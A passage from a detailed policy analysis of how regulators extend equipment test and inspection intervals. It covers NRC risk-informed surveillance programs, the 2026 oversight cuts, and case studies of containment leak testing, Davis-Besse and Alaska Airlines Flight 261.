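Southern Nuclear, by contrast, complained that some NRC reviewers had blocked longer repair times, despite acceptable risk figures, because they disliked how little redundancy remained during a repair. The company wanted the guide to state that an operator need not show protection against a single failure during a brief repair if the risk criteria are met. The agency objected that this was too prescriptive, though it acknowledged that people had interpreted defense in depth inconsistently.

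Both sides wanted flexibility where a rule would bind them. The industry has a fair point that a reviewer can reject almost anything by citing an undefined principle. The NRC's position is still stronger, because a definition based on the risk model would fail wherever the model does. Kee and Johnson quote the philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson, who warn that risk assessment can lead to a one-sided focus on dangers with meaningful probabilities. The NRC could address much of the industry's concern, without tying its decisions to a number, by explaining each refusal in terms of the seven considerations.

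### Less review from outside

The NRC also takes advice from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which Congress established in 1957. Under the rule that the NRC published in November 2026, the agency would stop referring license amendments to the committee. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the rule also limits the committee to reviews that the agency considers legally required and focuses it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research, and it would lose its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days.

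The rule carries out a 2025 executive order to reduce the committee to the legal minimum. It requires at least seven members, compared with nine over the past year and a legal maximum of 15. The NRC estimates total savings of $16.1 million. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the reform concentrates the committee's expertise where it matters most, and committee Chairman Greg Halnon said the rule reflects the committee's mission.

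The effect on individual test intervals should be small, because an operator in the frequency control program doesn't need the NRC's approval for each change, let alone the committee's advice. Outside review is more valuable for the methods and general rules used in hundreds of later decisions.

For example, the ACRS's letter on the July 2026 licensing overhaul, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), supported the proposal overall, including the continued requirement for defense in depth and safety margins. However, the ACRS questioned the draft guidance's statement that a reactor complying with the NRC's existing rules inherently has adequate defense in depth. It accepted this for the large conventional reactors those rules were written for, but saw no obvious reason to expect the same of new designs with different coolants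 and little operating experience. It asked the staff to say when a separate assessment is necessary.

The letter also warned that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally create new safety weaknesses. Under the proposal, operators would justify alternatives to existing acceptance criteria through a decision panel like the one for test intervals. More decisions would then depend on the judgment of such panels, and the committee that pointed out the gap in the guidance would have a narrower role.

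## Checking the change after it is made

When a decision panel approves testing a pump quarterly instead of monthly, it relies on a failure rate that the plant has not yet observed at the new interval. The operator therefore has to keep checking the pump. Under NEI's method, this monitoring should confirm that the longer interval has not made the pump fail more often than the analysis assumed. It should also ensure that the pump will not wear so much that it falls below its required performance before the next test.

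### Moving one step at a time

NEI normally has operators lengthen an interval one step at a time and pass two or three tests at each step before extending it again. A pump could still go from monthly to yearly testing in 27 months, after passing three quarterly tests and three half-yearly ones. A pump that developed faults at three times the assumed rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would have a 55 percent chance of passing all six.

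Failures are too rare to reveal a change quickly, so NEI recommends tracking measurements that worsen before equipment fails, such as a pump's flow and discharge pressure or the time a valve takes to open. Suppose a pump must deliver 500 gallons a minute, and its flow drops from 520 to 510 in a year. It has passed every test, but at that pace it will reach the limit in another year. Staff must report such a trend to the panel, which can shorten the interval or cancel the extension. Trending can warn of gradual wear but not of a sudden fault such as a broken wire.

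When an interval change adds very little risk, NEI generally asks for no monitoring beyond what the federal maintenance rule requires. This saves effort, but the decision to monitor less depends on the same risk estimate that monitoring is supposed to check.

If equipment on an extended interval fails a test, the operator must assess whether the longer interval helped cause the failure. If it did, the panel must restore the earlier interval. The longer interval would be a contributing cause if grease hardened while a pump stood idle for three months, but probably not if the pump had a manufacturing defect. If a defect caused the failure, the longer interval can stay, even though it may have left the plant with a broken pump for two extra months.

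Operators also reassess their intervals when they update the plant's risk model. They can keep the failure data from the original analysis, or use new records to show that reliability has not declined. NEI warns that collecting enough new data could take several years. If the plant exceeds the program's risk limits in the updated model, the operator must adjust the intervals.

### What one pump's record can show

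At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a pump develops an average of 0.44 faults in five years, or about 43,800 hours. If the rate has tripled, the average is about 1.3. The chance of going five years without a fault is 65 percent at the original rate and 27 percent at the tripled rate. A clean record therefore favors the original rate over the tripled rate by only 2.4 to one.

A failure is also inconclusive. An operator that restored monthly testing after a single failure in five years would do so for 35 percent of pumps whose failure rate had not changed. Waiting for two failures in that period would miss 62 percent of the pumps whose rate had tripled.

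The pump is on standby for 43,800 hours however often staff test it, so at a constant failure rate it develops the same number of faults. Quarterly tests find those faults later, so staff would also see evidence of a rise in the failure rate later.

An operator can fairly compare a pump's reliability before and after the change by counting failures per hour on standby. The share of tests that fail can mislead, because each quarterly test covers three times as many hours as a monthly one. At a constant rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a pump fails 0.73 percent of monthly tests and 2.2 percent of quarterly ones. Failures caused by starting the pump need to be compared per start, and quarterly testing provides only 20 starts in five years instead of 60.

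### Combining records from many plants

Records from many similar pumps can make it much easier to tell the two rates apart. The table assumes that someone counts all the failures over five years and raises an alarm if the total reaches a set number.

| Pumps | Expected failures, original rate | Expected failures, tripled rate | Failures that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a tripled rate |
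|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.3 | 2 | 7% | 38% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 13 | 9 | 3.5% | 91% |
| 30 | 13 | 39 | 24 | 0.5% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that the pumps share one failure rate and fail independently. In practice, the pumps should be of the same type, do similar work in similar conditions and receive similar maintenance. Plants must also agree on what counts as a failure. If one plant records a slow start as a failure and another records it as a minor defect, their combined failure count means little.

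Pooling can also hide a single bad pump. Suppose one of the 30 pumps has ten times the normal failure rate because it stands in a damp room. The expected total rises from 13 to about 17, still well below the alarm level. The plant with that pump would find about four failures in five years and should notice the problem. Pooled records are therefore good for detecting a moderate change across many pumps, but a large change in one pump is easier to see in its plant's own records.

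NEI lets an operator cite experience with similar equipment elsewhere when proposing an interval, but does not require plants to combine their results afterwards. A plant that extends an interval before others have tried it has little outside evidence.

### The program's record so far

The NRC approved NEI's current method in September 2007. An NRC notice (2009) then described TSTF-425, the template that plants use to join the surveillance frequency control program. According to the NRC's *Notice of Opportunity To Comment on Model Safety Evaluation* (2008), the program excludes some tests, including those that follow a particular event, those whose timing depends on the condition of the equipment, and those that another approved program already schedules.

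NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* reports that more than 80 percent of the US reactor fleet had adopted the program by 2018. It lists more than 270 changes, 14 of them at Exelon's Byron plant in Illinois. With roughly 100 reactors operating at the time, that is only three or four changes per participating reactor, so operators seem to have used the program sparingly, at least in those years.

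The article also describes the NRC reversing one of its own decisions. The agency had cited Byron for a violation because it thought interval changes in the program also needed a review under section 50.59. Its regional office rejected Exelon's appeal. After NEI objected, the NRC accepted that its position was wrong and withdrew the violation. The dispute was about which review process applied, and the article does not suggest that any of Byron's new intervals was unsafe.

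NRC inspectors can examine operators' changes to these intervals, so NEI's article goes too far in describing operators as free to set them without NRC oversight. Under the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), inspectors review at least 30 to 35 tests a year at most sites and are asked to consider including some whose interval the operator has changed. For those tests, they check that the equipment passed enough tests before a further extension, that the reported ΔCDF and ΔLERF are within the limits, that the panel approved the change and that the operator is monitoring the results.

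The inspectors do not have to review the risk calculation in depth. They can confirm that an operator reported a ΔCDF below 10⁻⁶ without checking whether the analyst left out a common-cause failure. The procedure also does not require them to pick any changed intervals to inspect.

Apparently no one has published a systematic evaluation of how equipment across the fleet has performed since its intervals changed, or a count of how many intervals panels have restored. Nguyen and Kitzmiller describe how analysts justified doubling two intervals, from 18 to 36 months for valves in a containment spray system and from 24 to 48 months for containment airlock doors. They report no later test results. The program may well have worked as intended, but its public record mostly shows how widely plants adopted it.

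Such an evaluation should be feasible because operators already record test failures and document each interval change. It would need the standby hours and failures for each type of equipment before and after the change, the number of intervals restored, and the reasons for restoring them.

### The NRC inspects less often

In 2026 the NRC lengthened many of its own inspection intervals. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a February staff paper by the agency's executive director, proposed most of the changes. Together with earlier changes, the proposal would cut routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent, from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250.

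The commissioners approved the plan with amendments on March 25, and the agency's acting secretary recorded the amendments in a memorandum (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Staff slides by Obadina and Siwy, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, give details of one amendment. The security figures in the table come from the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

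| Inspection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | One 490-hour and three 210-hour inspections every four years | One 175-hour inspection every three years |
| How the plant finds and corrects its own problems | Four inspectors every two years | Two inspectors every three years, with a narrower scope |
| Emergency plan changes, upkeep and drills | Every year | Every two years |
| Cybersecurity | Every two years | Every three years |
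| Radiation protection | Seven procedures | One inspection at each refueling outage and three others every three years |
| Security | 287 hours a year | 149 to 170 hours a year |

The engineering inspection changes most, falling from an average of 280 hours a year to about 58. Staff had proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners made it every three years. They also kept a team inspection that staff had wanted to drop, which takes about 35 hours a year. On these figures, the commissioners' amendments cut roughly 80 more hours a year than the staff plan would have, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives the total cut as 38 percent.

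At least two resident inspectors will stay at each operating plant. NRC staff also recommended no cut in the number of equipment tests that inspectors review, so the inspection most relevant to test intervals has not become less frequent. However, the NRC is ending its separate inspection of maintenance effectiveness and moving selected parts into other procedures. NEI's method relies heavily on maintenance monitoring to catch problems after an interval change, so it matters how much of that inspection the NRC keeps.

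### The case for fewer inspections

King mainly argues that plants perform much better than they did when the inspection program began in 2000, while inspection hours have fallen by only 7 percent. Accident precursors, which are events or equipment problems that bring a plant closer to core damage, have declined by about 60 percent. Since 2020, reactors have shut down suddenly about half as often as in the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Since 2015, inspectors have made an average of about 70 percent fewer serious findings a year than before, partly because the NRC changed how it grades security findings.

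Over ten years, inspections of how plants correct their own problems produced 972 findings, of which only 12 ranked above the lowest level of significance. Resident inspectors and smaller reviews, rather than the large team inspection held every two years, found all 12. Staff also said that the large team inspections for engineering were hard to manage, and that the smaller focused ones often returned to areas examined in earlier cycles.

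This evidence reasonably supports moving hours away from inspections that find little. It is weaker evidence that total inspection can safely fall by more than a third, because plants achieved their good record under the old schedule. Similarly, a pump's clean monthly tests do not show how it would perform after standing idle for a year. King acknowledges that the trends cannot show exactly how many inspection hours are needed.

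### Objections from commissioners and others

Commissioner Bradley Crowell voted for the plan but criticized parts of it. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he called the comparison with 2000 somewhat misleading, because inspection hours rose to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 before falling again. The NRC had therefore already cut inspection hours by about 16 percent from their peak. He also argued that the team inspection of how plants correct problems exists to check that the system works, so a lack of serious findings does not make the inspection useless.

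Crowell's strongest objection concerns the engineering inspection. The NRC had last changed it in 2023 and was due to review the results after the first four-year cycle. Crowell wanted to keep an annual inspection until a thorough review was done. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver agreed that better performance justified less oversight, but wanted to run the new engineering inspection for two years before making it triennial. The final decision suspended the planned review and ordered a new one 24 months after the new inspection begins, adopting neither commissioner's proposal.

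Under NEI's method, an operator must collect two or three good results before extending an interval again. The NRC did not apply a similar rule to itself. The comparison is only approximate because an inspection program has no failure rate to calculate, but the reason for waiting is the same. The new review may also come too early, because if the agency spreads its triennial inspections evenly, about a third of sites will not have had one after 24 months.

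The effect will be hard to measure because inspectors find fewer problems when they inspect less often. King notes that findings were lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. The NRC is also raising the threshold for documenting minor findings. A drop in findings after 2026 would therefore not show that plants had become safer. Sudden shutdowns and accident precursors are better measures because they depend less on inspection, but there are at most a few dozen precursors a year nationwide, so a real decline in safety could take years to detect.

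Others worry about independence. An unnamed NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find" (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). In the same article, Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan, where operators' self-inspections overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima accident. Resident inspectors remain on site at US plants, so the comparison fits some of the changes less well. It applies more directly to mock attacks on the plants, which the NRC will stop leading after 2028. Plants will then run these exercises themselves under NRC oversight. *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* (Gardner) reports that Edwin Lyman, a longtime critic of nuclear security, sees a potential conflict of interest. The NRC replies that the concern is much smaller because the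 exercises will focus on training instead of passing or failing a plant.

A smaller inspection program also depends more on each inspector's skill, and the agency has been losing experienced people. Crowell told senators in May that 510 employees had left in 16 months while only 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Resident inspectors will take over some work from regional specialists, and the commissioners ordered extra training for it. They also told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work, as the agency shifts resources from oversight to licensing. Crowell doubts that short courses can make these jobs interchangeable. He recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had faulted the NRC for concentrating on new licenses and neglecting plants already running.

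In September, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms. The commissioners had already ordered such an assessment, with a target date of December 2028. They had also allowed staff to increase inspections again after "a significant decline in safety performance", but did not define "significant". Crowell had asked staff to list, by the end of 2026, examples of results that would show the cuts had done harm, but the final instructions omit that request.

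## Three interval decisions and what followed

Few records show what happened to equipment after its test interval changed, but three decisions can be traced from request to outcome. The NRC let operators test the leak-tightness of the whole containment once in 15 years instead of three times in 10. It also let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run seven weeks past the date set for inspecting its reactor vessel head. Alaska Airlines, with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), greased and measured a critical part in the tails of its MD-80 aircraft less and less often.

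### The containment leak test

To test a whole containment, staff shut down the reactor, seal the building, pump in air and measure how fast it escapes. Until 1995, plants had to do this three times in ten years. The industry wanted to do it less often, arguing that other tests already found nearly all the leaks.

In those other, local tests, staff separately check the seals on airlocks, hatches and cable openings, and the valves that close off pipes running through the wall. *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (Dey and Skobla, 1995), the NRC's technical study for the change, reviewed about 180 whole-building tests. Only five, or about 3 percent, had failed because of leaks that local testing did not detect, and those leaks were only slightly above the permitted rate. Small leaks also add little to public risk, most of which comes from accidents that break the containment or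 bypass it. The study concluded that even testing the whole building just once every 20 years would raise risk imperceptibly.

The NRC allowed at most ten years between tests, and only for plants that had passed two whole-building tests in a row. According to EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, many operators began asking in about 2001 for a one-time extension to 15 years. The NRC approved these extensions case by case. One plant had been tested in April 1992, and its license, excerpted in the NRC's *Programs and Manuals*, allowed the next test to wait until May 2004. NEI (2007) then revised its testing guide to allow 15-year intervals permanently, using a risk method supplied by EPRI. The NRC accepted both the guide and the method in 2008, with conditions.

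EPRI's method starts from 217 whole-building tests, none of which had found a large leak. An estimate of zero would be too optimistic, so analysts count half a failure in 218 tests, which gives a large-leak probability of 0.23 percent. As with the pumps, this probability grows in proportion to the test interval. The table applies this method to a plant with a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, on the pessimistic assumption that every core damage accident with such a leak causes a large early release.

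| Schedule | Average life of a hidden leak | Chance of a large leak at a random moment | ΔLERF from the original schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests in ten years | 1.5 years | 0.23% | – |
| One test in ten years | 5 years | 0.76% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One test in 15 years | 7.5 years | 1.1% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Extending the interval from 10 to 15 years adds only 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ to LERF, which the NRC would class as very small. Measured from the original schedule, the increase is too large for that class, so the limit on the plant's total LERF also applies. EPRI's method uses the original schedule, so an operator cannot split one large extension into several that each look negligible.

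The NRC also set two limits specific to this test. The expected radiation dose to the surrounding population, added up over everyone exposed, may rise by no more than 1 person-rem a year or 1 percent of the total, whichever is larger. The chance that the containment fails if the core is damaged may rise by no more than 1.5 percentage points, and in the example it rises by 0.9.

The weak point is the 0.23 percent estimate. Finding no large leaks in 217 tests is also consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true probability as high as 1.4 percent. ΔLERF would then be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just above the range the NRC normally considers. However, the method sets a low threshold for a large leak, at 100 times the permitted rate. For a containment allowed to lose 0.1 percent of its air a day, that is 10 percent a day, while Nguyen and Kitzmiller's example of a large release empties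 the building in a day.

Old test results are also weak evidence about damage that develops with age. Many concrete containments have a thin steel liner, which can rust on its hidden side. For a 15-year interval, the guidance therefore calls for visual inspections of the containment before each leak test and during at least three outages between tests. In 2009, an inspection of this kind at Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania found a paint blister with a hole rusted through the liner behind it. A piece of wood left in the concrete during construction had caused the corrosion. The discovery supports relying on visual inspection between leak tests, although it also shows that such holes can form.

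The program is still in place, and the NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2023) updated the guidance for it. No US reactor has had a core damage accident since the change, so the evidence on how it has worked comes from the tests, and there are now far fewer of them. About 95 reactors would produce some 28 results a year on the original schedule and about six on the longest one, so the industry would take much longer to notice if containments began to leak more often.

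### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2002

The Davis-Besse decision concerned a single inspection. In spring 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a crack extends far enough, pressure can eject the nozzle, and cooling water escapes through the hole. In August, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

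The inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the plant stopped for refueling at the end of March 2002. FirstEnergy and the regulator agreed on a shutdown date of February 16.

#### What the NRC knew and what it calculated

The evidence strongly suggested that Davis-Besse had leaking nozzles. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had them, and three had cracks of the dangerous kind. FirstEnergy's analysts used a rate of 1.1 new leaks per reactor per year, based on 16 leaking nozzles at five of those reactors. Davis-Besse's license prohibited any leak through this part of the cooling system. But nobody could confirm a leak without shutting the reactor down and looking, and GAO says the NRC believed it needed direct proof to order a shutdown on that ground. The NRC instead drafted an order based on a potentially hazardous condition.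 It later told GAO that nobody had raised a legal objection to the draft.

To estimate the risk, the NRC multiplied the yearly frequency of a nozzle ejection by the chance that the resulting loss of water would damage the core:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

That would roughly double the plant's core damage frequency and is more than five times 10⁻⁵, the level above which the NRC does not normally consider a change. The NRC then multiplied the figure by 0.13, because the plant would run for only seven weeks of the year. This gave 7 × 10⁻⁶, which the NRC rounded down to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and judged acceptable.

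GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering and related fields, objected that the guide's limits apply to the yearly rate. The NRC correctly answered that seven weeks of operation cannot carry the same risk as a whole year, and some allowance for time is reasonable. But the result depended on an adjustment that the NRC could barely explain two years later. Its analyst first estimated the frequency of a nozzle ejection at 0.034 a year, then lowered it to 0.02 to reflect a best estimate of crack growth instead of a cautious one. At 0.034, the seven-week figure is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which exceeds the limit even by the NRC's own method. The agency did no uncertainty analysis, so decision makers had no warning that the result was this sensitive to the estimated frequency.

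#### What the estimate left out

NRC staff made a larger error by leaving corrosion out of the calculation. Reactor water contains boric acid, which can eat through the carbon steel of the vessel lid if the water seeps through a crack of any kind. The staff modeled cracks that might eject a nozzle, but they expected the hot water that seeped out to flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals, as it had at the six sister reactors.

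The consultants said staff should have expected worse, because acid becomes more concentrated as water evaporates. Tests published in the 1990s had shown corrosion of up to four inches a year at reactor temperatures, and the lid was six inches thick. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of the lessons learned, says the industry and the NRC had considered this kind of damage in 1993 and judged it unlikely because they expected someone to find the leak first.

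At Davis-Besse, that was a poor assumption. Staff could view the lid only through small openings, and FirstEnergy had put off improving access for more than a decade, mainly because of cost. Other signs were plentiful:

- Unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. After the plant repaired a faulty valve in 1999, the rate fell only to between 0.15 and 0.25.
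- Staff cleaned boric acid off the containment's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before.
- Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust.
- During the 2000 refueling outage, plant staff photographed rust-colored deposits on the lid. An employee said he had shown the photographs to an NRC inspector, who did not recall them.

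The license allowed one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage, and none of this exceeded that limit. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the worst corrosion had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC had also dropped its inspection of plants' corrosion control programs in 2000, because inspectors had rarely found time to do it.

#### How the NRC applied the five principles

The NRC had no specific guidance on ordering a shutdown, so it used the five principles it applies to license changes. Its conclusions changed as follows, according to GAO's report and the NRC's reply.

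| Principle | Staff view, September 2001 | NRC's written explanation, December 2002 | NRC regional report, February 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Met | Met; inspections followed the industry code | Not met; the plant had leaked for a long time |
| Defense in depth | Not met | Met; all three barriers intact | Not met; poor maintenance had weakened it |
| Safety margins | Not met | Met; even the largest known cracks left a margin | Not met; only the thin inner lining held the pressure |
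| Small increase in risk | Not met; the estimate was high and very uncertain | Met, at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Not met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Not relevant to so short a period | Not met |

Unlike the regional report, the September view was formed without hindsight. Between September and the decision in November, FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling, and bring the shutdown forward by six weeks. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". Staff thought the operator would help, but learned afterwards that he would also have other duties. GAO found no record of how these offers affected the four principles that staff had judged unmet.

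An exchange at the November 28 decision meeting may explain more. The manager in charge, Brian Sheron, asked whether staff could accept the February date, and three people objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until that date, and nobody did. It is much harder to say that a plant is unsafe than to object to a date. Under the five principles, the operator has to show that a change is acceptable. By asking whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe, the NRC shifted the burden of proof to its own staff, who could not inspect the nozzles.

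The inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The commissioners rejected this. The chairman replied on their behalf that one of the inspector general's five findings was partly correct and the rest were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (Meserve, 2003, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*). Because the decision was poorly documented, GAO found nothing in the records to settle the matter.

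#### What the inspection found

After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid. They found three cracked nozzles, about what NRC staff had predicted, and a hole the size of a pineapple, which the staff had not foreseen. The acid had eaten all the way through the carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining kept the water in. It was about 0.2 inches thick, was not designed to hold pressure, and had bulged and begun to crack. In 2004, the NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months. The repairs and the two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

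The delay probably did not cause much of this damage. The NRC points out that an inspection on December 31 would have found the same corrosion, and its inspection team thought the hole had been growing for at least four years. In 2007, however, the NRC learned of a report by Exponent, a consulting firm FirstEnergy had hired for an insurance dispute. The report concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, the seven-week delay mattered a great deal, but FirstEnergy had money at stake in the dispute, and the report contradicted the company's own earlier findings.

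An NRC official told Schaefer (*Regulating the NRC*, 2002) that the agency had considered only nozzle cracking and would have shut the plant down if it had known of a hole. The claim is believable, but the agency had no evidence that the lid was sound. An internal task force made 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency then required more thorough inspections of vessel lids and trained its inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion. The task force did not examine the shutdown decision in detail, because the inspector general was already doing so.

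### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. Its jackscrew assembly had failed because the threads of the assembly's bronze nut had worn away. A long steel screw, harder than the nut, turns inside it to tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail that points the nose up or down.

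Mechanics protected the nut by greasing the assembly to slow the wear and by periodically measuring the gap between screw and nut to check the wear. A new assembly has a gap of 0.003 to 0.010 inches, and the airline had to replace it when the gap exceeded 0.040 inches. The NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), traces how the airline changed the intervals for both tasks. Some intervals were set in months, and the investigators converted these to the hours shown in the table.

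| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| March 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

#### What justified each step

Most of the increases in the greasing interval came from changes to larger packages of maintenance work. From 1988, mechanics greased the jackscrew at every eighth routine "A check". When the airline extended the A check interval from 125 flight hours to 150 and then to 200, the greasing interval grew with it. The NTSB's chronology includes no separate reason for greasing the jackscrew less often either time.

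In July 1996, the airline set a separate eight-month limit for greasing the jackscrew. Its FAA inspector accepted this because the manufacturer's latest maintenance program allowed 3,600 flight hours or 15 months. That interval was weak support because nobody had studied the jackscrew to arrive at it. The group that wrote the program had extended a whole package of tasks together, without analyzing each one. It had not considered the manufacturer's earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and nobody consulted the design engineers. The FAA official who chaired the review board testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval.

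The wear check was also part of a package, the heavier "C check", and was done at every second C check. In 1996, Alaska extended the C check interval from 13 months to 15. It reviewed maintenance problems found on five of its little over 40 aircraft and sent the results to the FAA, which approved the change about a month later. The review identified two greasing tasks on other parts that needed shorter intervals, but it did not consider the wear check separately.

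The manufacturer recommended a wear check every 7,200 flight hours or 30 months, whichever came first. Alaska applied only the 30-month limit. Because it flew its aircraft many hours a month, 30 months came to about 9,550 flight hours, a third more than the manufacturer's limit.

The FAA reviewed some other changes even less. In 1997, the airline switched to a different grease without completing its internal approvals. It notified the FAA but did not have to justify the change, and the inspector later said, "I don't know that anybody caught that or noticed it". The NTSB ruled out the new grease as a cause of the wear, but a riskier change could have gone through the same way.

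#### The evidence nobody used

The manufacturer had known about fast wear for decades. In 1967, it reported that six jackscrews on the closely related DC-9 had worn at 0.0056 to 0.0073 inches per 1,000 flight hours, instead of the expected 0.001. It changed the materials, but in 1984 three more assemblies wore out prematurely, apparently for lack of grease, and an airline reported another in 1990. Each time, the manufacturer told operators to keep greasing every 600 hours. Alaska's maintenance department had received the letter that followed the 1990 case.

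These figures were enough to test the new interval. A typical new nut, with a gap of 0.007 inches, can wear another 0.033 inches before it reaches the limit. That much wear takes about 25,000 hours at the average rate in a 1991 survey of MD-80 operators, 0.0013 inches per 1,000 hours, but only 4,500 to 5,900 hours at the 1967 rates. Even at those rates, the originally recommended check every 3,600 hours would measure the nut at least once before it reached the limit. With checks every 9,550 hours, the gap could reach 0.060 to 0.077 inches before the first check.

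The check was meant to catch the rare nut that was wearing fast, usually because someone had not greased it properly, but the long interval looked safe because it was judged by average wear. A longer greasing interval also made poor greasing more dangerous. Missing one greasing left the assembly without fresh grease for 1,000 hours in 1987 and 5,100 hours by 1996.

#### The last check

Mechanics last checked the accident aircraft's jackscrew in September 1997, at 17,699 flight hours, according to Code7700's *Case Study Alaska Airlines 261*. They first measured a gap of 0.040 inches, which was at the limit, and planned to replace the nut. A repeat measurement gave 0.033 inches, and the aircraft went back into service.

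The next check was due at the end of March 2000, two months after the crash. Under the earlier 26-month interval, it would have been due around the end of November 1999. At the airline's usual rate of flying, the manufacturer's 7,200-hour limit would have required it in August 1999. Either earlier check might have prevented the crash, but only if the measurement was accurate. The NTSB found the method unreliable when mechanics performed it on the aircraft. Alaska's one clamping tool for the measurement was apparently homemade, and similar tools that the airline built after the crash gave readings up to 0.005 inches too low.

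The NTSB blamed insufficient greasing for the wear and named both longer intervals, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing factors. In its recommendations, the NTSB added that the aircraft had no backup to prevent disaster once the threads were gone. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* notes that investigators found the nut's grease passage plugged.

Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* attributed the loss to inadequate greasing combined with "the operator's extended interval" for wear checks. Boeing had by then taken over the manufacturer, whose own program allowed even longer between greasings than Alaska did. Alaska Airlines' submission instead emphasized "confusing and inconsistent procedures and recommendations" that had since changed. Both companies have a point, since Alaska stayed within the recommended greasing interval but went longer than the recommended flight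 hours between wear checks.

Inspections after the crash suggest that the problem went beyond one aircraft. Six of Alaska's 34 MD-80s (18 percent) failed, compared with 16 of 1,073 elsewhere (1.5 percent), according to The Seattle Times' *Did Alaska Airlines' 'can-do' ethic go too far?* (2000). These figures show that one airline's fleet can wear very differently from the industry average that supported the longer interval. They don't isolate the effect of the intervals, since Alaska's mechanics may also have greased less carefully.

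### Comparing the three decisions

| | Containment leak test | Davis-Besse | Flight 261 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence of condition | Direct leak measurements from many plants | No full inspection; sister reactors suggested leaks | Problem reports from five aircraft, with no separate look at jackscrew wear |
| Known way for damage to develop | Hidden rust in the liner, addressed by visual inspection | Boric acid corrosion, left out of the estimate | Fast wear from poor greasing, not considered |
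| Other tests covering the gap | Local tests found nearly all leaks | Leakage monitoring, with a limit 40 times the leak that mattered | Greasing and wear checks, both less frequent from 1996 |

The containment decision was the good one, even though it made the largest extension. The containment test went to about five times its original interval, while the last extension of Alaska's wear check lengthened that interval by only about half and Davis-Besse's delay lasted seven weeks. The containment decision had better support because regulators knew which leaks the whole-building test had found and which of those another test would miss. At Davis-Besse and Alaska, the people deciding had much less evidence about the part that was failing.

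The Alaska case also shows the danger of extending two related tasks separately. Greasing prevented wear, and the wear check was meant to detect it if greasing failed. The airline lengthened both intervals in 1996, and neither review seems to have covered the possibility that mechanics would grease poorly and nobody would measure the nut for 30 months. The nut had no backup, so those two tasks provided most of the protection. A containment leak, by contrast, matters mainly after several other safeguards have failed.

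Three selected cases cannot show how often such decisions go wrong. Davis-Besse and Flight 261 have detailed public records because they ended badly enough that outside investigators examined them. NRC officials told GAO that they use the process behind the Davis-Besse decision for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. Most never received such an investigation, so nobody knows how many rested on equally thin evidence and turned out well.

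## How aviation, railway and medical device regulators judge significance

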